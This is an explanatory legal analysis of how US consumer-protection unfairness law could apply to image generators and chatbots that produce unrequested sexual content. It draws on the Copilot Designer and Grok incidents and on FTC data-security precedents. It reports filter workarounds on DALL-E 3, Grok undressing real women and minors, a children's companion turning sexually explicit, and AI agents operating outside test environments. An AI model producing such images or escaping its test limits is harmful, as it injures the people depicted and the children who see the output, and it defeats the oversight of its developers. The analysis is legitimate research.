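# Applying Consumer Protection Unfairness Law to Unsafe Outputs of Generative AI

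## The unfairness test and who enforces it

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the broadest consumer protection law in the United States, forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against nearly every kind of business. Banks, airlines and a few other industries have other regulators instead, but software companies have no such exemption. Section 5 therefore applies to a company that offers the public a generative AI model, which is a system that produces text, images or video in response to a written request (a prompt).

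Generative models sometimes produce content that hurts people, such as a sexually explicit picture in response to an ordinary prompt. This kind of failure is a good test of how far Section 5 extends, because often nobody has lied to the user and the user has done nothing wrong. In those cases, a claim would have to rest on unfairness rather than deception.

### The three limbs

The Act did not define "unfair" until 1994, when Congress added Section 5(n), which appears in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Under Section 5(n), the FTC may not declare a practice unfair unless it meets three conditions, or limbs.

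First, the practice must be one that "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". A small loss can qualify if enough people bear it. When the pest control company Orkin raised the annual fee on 207,000 contracts that had promised a fixed price, each customer lost about seven dollars a year, and the FTC still found the injury substantial, according to J. Howard Beales, a former director of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection. Because the test includes practices that are "likely to cause" injury, the FTC can act on a risky AI product before the harm has happened.

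The injury must also be one "which is not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves". If people could have seen the danger and chosen differently, the law leaves the choice to them, even when they choose badly. Beales gives fast food and fast cars as examples of things that an agency might think harmful on balance but has no grounds to ban under this test.

Finally, the injury must be "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". The FTC considers both the practice's benefits to people, such as lower prices or convenience, and the burdens a remedy would impose on them. A practice that injures some people can be lawful if it helps others enough.

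The end of Section 5(n) lets the FTC consider "established public policies" as evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for its decision. Many legislatures have passed laws against nonconsensual intimate images, which are sexual images of a real person, photographed or generated, made or shared without that person's consent. The FTC could cite those laws as evidence that such images injure people, but it would still have to prove all three limbs of the unfairness test for the particular practice it wanted to stop.

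### How the test arose

Congress made public policy a secondary consideration in response to a specific episode. The ban on unfair practices was added to the FTC Act in 1938, and until 1964 the FTC mostly used "unfair and deceptive" as a single phrase. That year, in a rule on cigarette advertising and labeling, the agency set out three factors for unfairness alone: whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. The Supreme Court mentioned these factors with apparent approval in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), though it ruled against the agency.

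The Court gave no guidance on how to weigh the factors, and the FTC came to treat any one of them as enough to make a practice unfair. It could therefore ban a practice for offending public policy without asking whether the practice hurt anyone. Beales describes a proposed FTC rule that would have confined advertisers of over-the-counter drugs to the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels. The FTC had compiled an extensive record for the rule, but nothing in it addressed whether other truthful wording harmed consumers.

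The backlash came over an FTC proposal to restrict television advertising to children. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and describes it as a limit on advertisements for sugary foods during children's programs. Beales, who thinks the effort was an abuse of the doctrine, describes it as an attempt to ban all advertising directed to children. The Washington Post's editorial board wrote that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Congress at one point withheld the FTC's funding and shut it down for several days. In 1980, Congress suspended the children's advertising proceeding and put a moratorium on new rules against advertising as an unfair practice. Judge Wald (1985) recounted this sequence in an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington.

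In December 1980 the FTC answered its critics with a policy statement, written as a letter to two senators whose subcommittee was planning hearings on unfairness. All five commissioners signed it. They made consumer injury the main concern and set out the three tests that Congress later adopted. They abandoned the "immoral or unscrupulous" factor, reasoning that the agency had never relied on it alone and that truly unethical conduct nearly always injures consumers. They left public policy a larger role than it has today, because they thought a sufficiently clear policy could settle the question of injury by itself. The agency retreated from that position in a 1982 letter to Congress, and Section 5(n) then ruled it out.

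The statute overrides the 1980 statement's position on public policy, but on most other points the statement is still the fullest explanation of the test's three parts. Any case about explicit images will have to address the statement's passage on emotional harm.

The commissioners of 1980 expected markets to correct themselves as long as people could choose freely, and they meant to use the unfairness test where a seller's conduct interfered with that choice. Herrine, in *Unfairness, Reconstructed*, calls this view "consumer sovereignty" and argues that it dominated for four decades, until regulators in the Biden administration began to use unfairness directly against harm and against sellers' power over buyers. In a case about AI output, a follower of the older view would ask whether a user who typed a harmless prompt had any real choice about what appeared on the screen. Herrine would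 put more weight on the company's control over the model, which the user lacks. Both would have to apply the same three limbs of the test, and unrequested explicit output looks like a plausible candidate for unfairness under either view.

Under the older view, a practice can be unfair without involving trickery. Wald's opinion concerned an FTC rule against certain terms in consumer loans, such as those that let a lender seize a borrower's household goods without going to court. The challengers argued that the agency could intervene only where a seller had used deceit or coercion or had withheld important information. The court disagreed and upheld the rule. An AI company can therefore commit an unfair practice even if it has been candid with its users. Wald also remarked that the three-part test does little to identify which kinds of practices and injuries it covers, which is largely why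 its application to AI outputs remains open.

### Unfairness and deception

Suppose a company sells an image generator and advertises it as safe for children. A child asks for a picture of a day at the beach, and the generator returns a nude. The FTC could charge the company with deception, which it defines as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably (FTC, 2025). A claim is material if it matters to the decision to buy or use the product, and a promise of safety for children matters to parents.

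Deception requires no proof of actual injury, as Lesley Fair (2019) notes in an outline of advertising law, so the FTC would not have to prove that the picture injured the child. It also would not have to weigh the generator's benefits. Beales calls deception a shortcut through the unfairness test because false claims about things that matter to buyers almost never have benefits to weigh.

Now suppose the company sells the same generator but makes no claim about safety. The child sees the same picture, but the company has told the parents nothing false. An omission can sometimes count as deception, so the FTC might argue that the company's silence misled them. The best guide to that argument is the FTC's 1984 decision in International Harvester. The company had not warned farmers that fuel could spurt from the tank of its tractors and ignite. The FTC held that this silence was not deceptive,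 because fewer than one tractor in 100,000 had such an accident, so the tractors were still fit for ordinary use and the company had broken no implied promise. But it found the same silence unfair, because the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost almost nothing, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger.

The reasoning applies fairly well to image generators. If a generator produced explicit images so often that it was unfit for ordinary use, the FTC could perhaps treat the company's failure to disclose the problem as deceptive. If it did so only once in many thousands of prompts, the agency would probably have to rely on unfairness, which carries a heavier burden of proof.

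Unfairness is important for unsafe outputs because an unfairness charge concerns the model and how the company released it, whatever the marketing said. A company can protect itself against many deception charges by deleting a sentence from its marketing, without changing the model's behavior.

### How a case runs

An FTC case starts with an investigation, which the agency usually keeps confidential. Its staff can send the company a civil investigative demand, a formal order to produce documents, give testimony or answer written questions, and a federal court can enforce the demand if the company refuses. News of an investigation sometimes gets out anyway. Zweifel-Keegan's October 2026 column *A view from DC* relayed reports that the FTC was investigating the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the evaluation group METR over incidents in which AI agents had operated outside their test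 environments.

If the FTC's commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. A company that contests it gets a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who takes evidence much as a trial court would. Either side can appeal the result to the commissioners, and a company that loses there can take the case to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can also bypass its own hearings and ask a federal district court for an injunction.

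Many companies settle instead. In a consent order, the company accepts binding terms for its future conduct, admits no liability and gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC normally invites public comment for thirty days before it makes the order final. Once the order is final, the company can face a civil penalty for each violation of it. Whether the FTC can also recover money for the original conduct is a harder question.

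Other companies' lawyers study consent orders closely to learn what the FTC considers illegal and what remedies it will accept. But a consent order binds only the company that signed it. No judge has tested the legal theory behind the settlement, and the company may have settled only because fighting would have cost more. If the FTC wins a contested case in its own hearings, it can seek penalties from any other company that knowingly does the same thing, but since 1994 the Act has excluded consent orders from that power.

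Most of the FTC's orders on data security, and most of its orders to delete AI models, are settlements, so a court that later considers the same legal theory can reject it. Wald wrote in 1985 that judges have the final word on what a statute means, although her court gave considerable deference to the FTC's own reading. The Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024, so a court today would interpret Section 5(n) for itself. Arguments that rely on the FTC's settlements as precedent should therefore be made with caution.

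The FTC can also reverse its own position, so its orders don't settle the law on AI tools. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that the agency was stretching its authority by penalizing the maker of a multipurpose tool because other people could misuse it. In late 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC vacated the order, concluding that the original case had not met the requirements of Section 5.

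Reversals of this sort may become more common. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, without cause (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners from removal at will. It doesn't change Section 5(n), but it gives the President more influence over which cases the FTC brings.

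### State law

Most states have their own statutes against unfair or deceptive practices, often modelled on Section 5, though their definitions of "unfair" differ. A state can bring a case under its own statute over an AI product that the FTC has decided not to pursue. Herrine notes that many of these statutes also let private individuals sue, which Section 5 does not.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which Section 5 would override state AI laws that conflict with it, and it named Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the proposal concerns deception, specifically the undisclosed steering of a model's outputs toward ideological ends. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) notes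 that the agency acknowledged that the FTC Act contains no express clause displacing state law. The privacy group EPIC (2026) told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state laws. A general state ban on unfair practices seems a poor target for the FTC's theory, because it does not order anyone to make a model's answers less accurate.

### The question for AI outputs

The FTC or a state would have to challenge a company's decision to release a model that produces unrequested explicit output and to keep offering it without adequate safeguards, such as filters, safety training and age limits. Unfairness law applies to practices, and a single bad picture is hardly a practice. The decision is unfair if it causes or threatens substantial injury, the people it hurts could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and the model's benefits do not outweigh it. A company that prevails on any one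 of these three elements defeats the federal charge. The analysis may differ for an adult user, a child, and a real person who appears undressed in an image and may never have used the product.

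## How generators produce explicit images nobody asked for

In March 2024, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, sent the FTC a letter about his company's public image generator. Jones wrote that the tool sometimes put half-dressed women into pictures of car accidents. This is unrequested explicit output, meaning sexual content that a model produces without the user requesting it.

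### The Copilot Designer letters

The tool, Copilot Designer, ran on OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3. OpenAI was the developer (the company that trained the model), and Microsoft was the deployer (the company that offered it to the public in a product).

In December 2023, Jones was testing DALL-E 3 on his own initiative when he found a way around some of its filters. Microsoft told him to take the matter to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to suspend the model, but deleted it after his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department had demanded its removal. Exploiting that flaw took deliberate effort, but his later tests produced sexualized images from a prompt that didn't ask for them. Jones (2024) reports in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* that the prompt "car accident" produced an image of a woman kneeling in front of a car in only her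 underwear, and several images of women in lingerie sitting on the hood or walking in front of the car.

Jones sent Microsoft's board an archive of more than 200 troubling images. He didn't report how many prompts it took to collect them, and many of his complaints concerned violence or other subjects, so his letters show that the failure happened but not how often. It was at least easy to reproduce, since CNBC recreated nearly all of his examples with the standard version of the product, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

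OpenAI knew of this tendency before Jones found it. In October 2023 it published a system card for DALL-E 3, a public account of the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested them. OpenAI wrote in it that harmless prompts could occasionally lead an early version to produce "suggestive or borderline racy content", particularly in images of women. Jones argued that the version in Copilot Designer still had the problem. The system card doesn't prove that, but it would make it hard for OpenAI or Microsoft to argue that nobody could have foreseen such images.

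Jones first asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he asked it to add a warning and to change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". On March 6, 2024, he asked Microsoft's board for an independent investigation into the marketing of AI products with undisclosed risks. He asked the FTC to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers, and to work with companies on disclosure, but he did not ask it to sue. His main grievance, that Microsoft advertised the tool as safe for everyone while knowing otherwise, is closer to deception than to unfairness.

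The FTC confirmed that it had the letter but declined to comment further. Microsoft told the Associated Press, whose story ran in The Durango Herald, that it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels to him. Jones had already tried those channels and thought them inadequate because reports went to a shared email address and got no tracking number.

Within days Microsoft blocked several of the prompts that had caused trouble, including "pro choice" and "four twenty", and warned users that they could lose access for repeated violations. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that violent car crash scenes were still a problem. ForkLog, relaying CNBC's tests, reported that "car accident" still produced images of women in revealing clothing. Blocking prompts is a poor remedy here because the prompts are harmless and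 people have good reasons to type them.

Jones also told the Associated Press that people who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's ChatGPT avoided many of these images because OpenAI had put different safeguards around the same model. If he was right, a deployer's safeguards can determine whether the public sees a flaw in the developer's model.

### Grok's "spicy" setting

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, a feature that makes pictures from a prompt and turns them into short videos. The user picks one of four presets for the video, one of which is "spicy".

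The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes a reporter's first attempt to use the feature. The reporter asked for images of Swift celebrating at the Coachella festival "with the boys", chose one of her in a skirt and halter top, selected "spicy" and confirmed a birth year. The generated video showed Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing in a thong.

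The reporter had not asked for nudity, although anyone who selects "spicy" should expect something suggestive. The preset did not always produce nudity, and some other videos showed only suggestive movement. When the reporter asked the image generator directly for nude pictures, it returned blank squares. So xAI had a working block on nudity in the image generator, but its video preset sometimes produced nudity without a request. xAI's own acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

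### Grok's image editing, December 2025 and January 2026

Grok also has an account on the social network X, where anyone can tag it in a reply to have it alter a photograph that someone else posted. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

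Several groups tried to measure what followed. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, sampled the account's output for the nonprofit AI Forensics. A Bloomberg story in The Star, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), reports a one-day count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives the New York Times's estimate and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's underlying counts.

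| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud, AI Forensics | Dec 25 to Jan 1 | An AI model labelled 20,000 images; manual check of 100 | 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, Jan 5 to 6 | Analysis of images the account posted | About 6,700 an hour "sexually suggestive or nudifying"; 85% of Grok's images sexualized |
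| Conger and colleagues, New York Times | Dec 31 to Jan 8 | Two AI models labelled 525,000 images, with some manual review; estimate for 4.4 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in The Decoder | Dec 29 to Jan 8 | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 random images; estimate for 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualized images of adults or children |

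The totals are closer when converted to daily rates, which are roughly 160,000 images for Oh, 200,000 for the Times and 270,000 for the Center. Different definitions probably explain much of the remaining gap. The Times counted only women and described its estimate as conservative, while the Center included men and children and treated swimwear as sexual. Oh's 85% is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If it applies to the same day as the hourly count, it implies a total of about 190,000 images, far below the Times's daily average of 490,000, so Oh may have seen only part of the output.

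The Center extrapolated its figure for children, more than 23,000 images, from 101 images in its sample. Bouchaud's 2% covers everyone who looked 18 or younger, however they were dressed. A manual check of that subset found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

Court documents sometimes get these differences wrong. The complaint in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), one of several lawsuits over Grok, at one point describes the Times's 1.8 million images as showing real women, men and children. That figure covers only women, and neither of the Times's two models checked whether the women were real. The complaint also dates the Center's 3 million images to after Musk's December 31 post, although the Center's count began two days earlier.

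All four estimates mostly describe what Grok did when users asked. Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of replies that tagged Grok, the person tagging it had not written the original post. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* describes a smaller sample of about 500 posts, collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, in which nearly three-quarters asked for clothing to be added to or removed from real women or minors without their consent. Although the Grok numbers are strong evidence about requested undressing, they provide almost no evidence about how often a model undresses someone unprompted.

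The people in the photographs had little control over how their images were used. One woman told Bloomberg that two strangers had altered a picture of her with her boyfriend at a bar, and that X never answered her reports. A performer posted a refusal of consent and tried blocking Grok, but said neither worked.

Musk responded publicly that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 8, X limited image generation on the Grok account to paying users, and the following week it announced a block on pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok's separate website and app kept producing far more explicit material. The speed of the drop on X suggests that xAI could have reduced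 the problem there much sooner.

### Why a harmless prompt can produce a sexual image

An image model usually starts from random noise and turns it, step by step, into a picture that fits the prompt. The prompt "car accident" doesn't specify most of the picture, including whether anyone is present and what they are wearing. The model fills in the rest with what tended to accompany similar words in its training data, which for most models is a vast collection of captioned images from the web. If pictures of women beside cars were often lingerie shots, a woman in lingerie is a statistically reasonable addition. This plausibly explains Jones's images, though nobody outside the two companies can check it against the data.

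Some phrases reliably trigger such associations. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) describes a set of fifty test prompts, each a country's name followed by the word "body". The wording is innocent, but researchers use the set to test safety methods because it is known to make image models produce nudity.

Developers may not be able to solve the problem just by removing explicit images from the training data. In a controlled experiment reported in *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model several times on collections in which between 0% and 9.6% of the images were unsafe. They then gave each version 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

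On the harmless prompts, a safety classifier (a model that labels images as safe or unsafe) flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of the results. This rate did not rise with the amount of unsafe training data, and it was low enough that classifier error could explain it. On the adversarial prompts, unsafe training images made the model more likely to produce harmful content, with the rate rising from 18.3% for the version trained on the cleanest data to 29.2% for the version trained on the most contaminated.

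This is the best evidence against a simple explanation based on scraped data, but it doesn't show that commercial products are safe. The experiment's main training images came from other image generators, so they may lack some patterns found in web images. An image can also pass a safety classifier and still teach a model to associate secretaries with low-cut blouses. And an average over 1,000 prompts can hide a few phrases that produce unsafe images nearly every time. However, the 1% includes violence, weapons and other categories as well as sex, so the rate for sexual content alone must be lower.

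Developers usually adjust a model after this first stage of training, which can introduce another bias. Many use a reward model, which scores pictures by how much people are likely to prefer them. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) took ordinary prompts, such as a photo of a woman holding a cellphone, and repeatedly altered the starting noise so that the picture would score higher. Some of the people pictured lost clothing as the scores rose. With a widely used reward model called PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. In the worst pairing of reward model and image generator, the overall rise was 25 points.

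Those figures count mildly suggestive pictures the same as nudes, because the researchers included everything their four-grade classifier rated above "neutral". They also optimized each picture individually on openly available models, which is a more aggressive use of a reward model than many products make. Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on the user asking for anything sexual, so a company that tunes its generator toward what people like may also be making it show more bare skin.

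Not every test finds that generators sexualize women by default. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters judged images of women from neutral prompts less sexual than images from other conditions. The tendency seems to vary with the model and the prompt's wording.

The product built around the model can also cause failures. Some services use a language model to expand short prompts before sending them to the image model. This usually improves the picture, but it can also add a woman, a pose or a style of dress that the user never mentioned, and the user may never see the expanded prompt. Similarly, when a user taps a preset such as "spicy", the service applies instructions that the company wrote.

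The last step is usually a filter on the finished image. A classifier scores the image, and the company chooses the score above which it blocks the image. This filter matters more for unrequested output than a prompt filter does, because a prompt filter can't detect the problem when the prompt is harmless. Its results depend heavily on the classifier and the threshold. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers on the same set of generated images, the strictest flagged 19.3% as unsafe and the most lenient 9.2%. A stricter setting blocks more explicit images but also more innocent ones.

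Neither of the 2026 experiments measured a commercial product, so it remains uncertain how often ordinary users receive explicit images they didn't request. Even a low rate could affect many people. Musk said that users had made more than 34 million images with Grok Imagine within days of its launch. If one in 10,000 of those had been explicit without the user requesting it, there would have been more than 3,400 such images.

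### Children's accounts and companion chatbots

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), using accounts set up for users aged 13 to 17. Grok produced images of men in suits for the prompt "CEO" and women in revealing clothing for "secretary". The testers also obtained sexualized images with Grok's Kids Mode switched on, though the assessment does not make clear how much their prompts encouraged such images.

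Text can also become sexual unprompted. Grok offers companions, animated characters that hold continuing conversations with a user. An adult companion called Ani steers chats toward sex, and the app sends notifications inviting users to resume sexual scenarios. An adult who chose Ani probably expected some of this. There is less reason to expect it from Good Rudi, a red panda and the only companion available to users who report being under 18. Common Sense Media found that in long conversations, Good Rudi began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit sexual content. The testers did not report how often this happened, but the finding suggests that a safeguard can pass a short test and fail in prolonged use.

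### The four situations

These cases differ in who is hurt and what the user asked for. Two of the four below involve a depicted person, meaning a real person shown in a generated image.

1. **An adult user sees unrequested explicit output.** An adult types "car accident" into Copilot Designer and receives a picture of a woman in her underwear.
2. **A child sees unrequested explicit output.** The prompt and the picture may be identical, but the viewer is a minor, perhaps using an app that the company rated as suitable for everyone.
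3. **The model undresses a real person although the user did not ask.** The Verge's test is the clearest example, though the choice of "spicy" gives xAI an argument that the user asked for something close to it.
4. **A user asks the model to undress a real person.** Most of the Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026 belong here. The output is what the user wanted, and the person it injures is the depicted person.

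## Data security cases as a model for unsafe releases

The closest precedents for a case about weak safeguards come from data security. Since 2005 the FTC has argued that a company commits an unfair practice if it fails to take reasonable care of its customers' data, even if it promised them nothing and the data was stolen by someone else. In a case over an image generator, the FTC would likewise have to treat the company's failure to do something, such as test the model or filter its output, as a practice that injures people.

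### BJ's Wholesale

Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* (2005) describes the action against BJ's Wholesale Club as the first FTC action based solely on missing safeguards. The FTC's earlier security cases had focused on what companies told their customers.

Thieves copied the details of credit and debit cards used at BJ's onto counterfeit cards and bought several million dollars' worth of goods. According to SC Magazine's *BJ’s Wholesale Club settles FTC charges of lax security*, the FTC accused BJ's of leaving the card data unencrypted, keeping it for up to 30 days in violation of bank security rules, storing it in files that opened with well-known default passwords, and doing little to block or detect intruders on its networks. Banks had to cancel and reissue thousands of cards, and the FTC reported that claims against BJ's totaled about $13 million by May 2005.

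The FTC combined these lapses into a single "failure to employ reasonable and appropriate security measures", called that failure a practice, and alleged that it met each part of the unfairness test. Later complaints used nearly the same wording.

Goldman (2005), in *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security*, saw nothing unusual in BJ's conduct, apart from getting caught and keeping the data too long. The FTC seemed to imply that every database of card numbers needed encryption and restricted access, though it had issued no such rule for retailers. BJ's settled, so no court considered whether the company could have known what the law required.

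### Wyndham and fair notice

A federal appeals court first ruled on the theory ten years later, in the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Hackers had broken into the Wyndham hotel group's computer systems three times. In April 2008, they guessed their way into an administrator's account, took data on more than 500,000 accounts, and sent it to a domain in Russia. They returned in March 2009 and went unnoticed for two months, and Wyndham later found the same malicious software they had used in the first attack. The third break-in came late that year. The FTC estimated that the attacks affected 619,000 consumers and led to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

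The alleged security failures were basic. Hotels stored card numbers in readable text. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's maker. Wyndham let another hotel connect a computer whose operating system had gone more than three years without a security update.

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The court found no authority for this and reasoned that a company can be liable for harm it could foresee, even when someone else is the more immediate cause. Wyndham did not claim that the break-ins were unforeseeable. It also warned that the FTC would soon be suing supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell.

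Wyndham's more serious argument was that it lacked fair notice, because the FTC had never explained which security measures Section 5 required. The Constitution bars the government from punishing people under a law too vague to follow. The Third Circuit answered that the degree of notice required depends on who interprets the law. When judges defer to an agency's interpretation, a company is entitled to know that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty", because an agency can choose a stricter one than a court would. But Wyndham had repeatedly insisted that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. The judges therefore interpreted the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant.

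That is a much easier standard for the FTC to meet. Under Section 5(n), companies should expect a cost-benefit analysis, in which a court compares the probability and size of harms that consumers can't avoid with the cost to consumers of stronger security. Notice is adequate if a company can reasonably foresee that a court might find against it. The court thought Wyndham could have foreseen this because it had no firewall at critical points and had already suffered two intrusions. Wyndham could also have consulted a 2007 FTC guidebook and the agency's earlier complaints. The court's opinion included a table matching the allegations against Wyndham with those in a 2006 complaint against the payment processor CardSystems.

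Courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of statutes, so the easier standard probably applies to most new unfairness suits. This change weakened the FTC's control over the meaning of "unfair," but it also made it harder for companies to argue that they lacked fair notice.

*Wyndham* has two limits as a precedent. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it took the FTC's allegations as true, and the company settled in December 2015 before any judge decided whether its security was unfair. The FTC's argument that guests couldn't avoid the harm also relied partly on Wyndham's privacy policy, which the agency said overstated the company's security. The court left open whether the claim would have worked without that policy, so the case doesn't settle whether a similar claim would work against an AI company that makes no promises about safety.

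### D-Link and the need for a victim

In January 2017 the FTC sued D-Link, a maker of routers and internet-connected cameras, over flaws that included fixed login credentials in its camera software. That September, Judge James Donato of the federal district court in San Francisco dismissed the unfairness count. The FTC had not identified anyone whose information had been stolen or whose device had been compromised, and Donato held that a mere possibility of injury was not enough. He allowed the agency to amend that count, but it pursued only its surviving deception claims and settled in 2019.

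This ruling affects what evidence the FTC would bring in an AI case. Shane Jones's images from Copilot Designer and Common Sense Media's findings about Grok both came from testing. Such tests show flaws, as security researchers' work did for D-Link's products, but they don't identify an injured consumer. To avoid D-Link's result, the FTC would want complaints from ordinary users or company logs showing that harmless prompts had produced explicit images. The FTC would not have this problem with the Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026, because some of the women in them have come forward.

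Donato also suggested that people who buy a device that is not reasonably secure have arguably suffered another kind of injury, because they lost money on the purchase, and small losses add up across many buyers. A parent who pays for an image generator that is unfit for a child might make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker for a free product.

### LabMD and intangible injury

The FTC's case against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, produced the fullest argument over what counts as injury. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), the laboratory's billing manager installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer in 2005 to download music and videos, and set it to share a documents folder. The folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of roughly 9,300 patients.

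In 2008 a security company called Tiversa found and downloaded the file. Tiversa made its money by hunting for leaked files and selling its services to the companies that had leaked them. It falsely told LabMD that other people were searching for and downloading the file. When LabMD declined to buy its services, Tiversa reported LabMD to the FTC, and Tiversa's chief executive told an employee to put LabMD at the top of the list of companies it reported.

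The FTC issued a complaint in 2013, and LabMD stopped operating the following January. In 2015 an administrative law judge dismissed the case. Nobody had proved that any outsider except Tiversa had downloaded the file, and the judge refused to treat hypothetical future harm as likely.

The commissioners unanimously reversed that decision in July 2016. According to the FTC's announcement, they held that the unauthorized disclosure of medical information is "in and of itself a substantial injury", so the agency did not have to show that anyone had lost money. WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision* notes that the commissioners cited broad recognition in federal and state law that such disclosure is harmful. The FTC could make a similar argument from the laws against nonconsensual intimate images.

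The commissioners held separately that leaving the file on LimeWire for eleven months was "likely" to cause injury. *FTC Finds “Harm” in LabMD Data Security Practices* (Alvarez, Dugan and Bower, 2016) explains that the agency considered the chance of the harm together with its size, so a small chance of a very serious injury could count as "likely" even if the injury was not probable. The agency modeled this approach on International Harvester, a case about rare but severe tractor fires.

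LabMD appealed, and in November 2016 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, suspended the FTC's order while it considered the case. The judges doubted both holdings. They noted that, according to both the 1980 policy statement and the Senate report on Section 5(n), emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. They also did not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood". These views were preliminary, because LabMD only had to raise a serious legal question to get the suspension. The court never returned to either point.

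The dispute over "likely" may matter less for AI outputs than it did for LabMD, which had leaked one file once. If a generator produces an explicit image once in 10,000 harmless prompts, any particular user is unlikely to see one on a given day, but across tens of millions of prompts somebody almost certainly will. If the practice is the release of the model to the public, the relevant likelihood is arguably that of injury to any user. And once real people have seen such images, the FTC can allege that the practice "causes" injury, without having to show that future injury is likely.

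### LabMD and the need for a specific wrong

The Eleventh Circuit issued its final ruling in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* in June 2018. Tjoflat (2018) wrote for the court that substantial injury alone does not make a practice unfair. The FTC must also find its standard of unfairness in the Constitution, a statute or the common law, the rules judges have built up through past decisions. The commissioners had not named a source, but Tjoflat thought they were relying on the common law of negligence, which makes people liable for carelessly invading certain protected interests. He then assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice.

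This requirement is hard to reconcile with the secondary role that Section 5(n) gives to public policy. Tjoflat took it from the 1980 policy statement, but the commissioners who wrote that statement also said that unjustified consumer injury can be sufficient "by itself". The Third Circuit had quoted that passage in *Wyndham*. Because the court assumed the point in the FTC's favor, the requirement was not necessary to the result. A law review comment, *Policing Cyberspace*, describes the court's discussion of the FTC's powers as brief dicta, meaning remarks that do not bind later courts.

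A court that adopted the requirement would probably treat the four situations differently. When a model generates a nude image of a real person, the FTC could cite privacy law and the statutes on nonconsensual intimate images, though many of those statutes punish only deliberate acts. When a child sees an explicit image, the FTC could cite laws that restrict giving sexual material to minors. It would have much less to cite when an adult sees an unwelcome nude image, since negligence law rarely compensates momentary shock.

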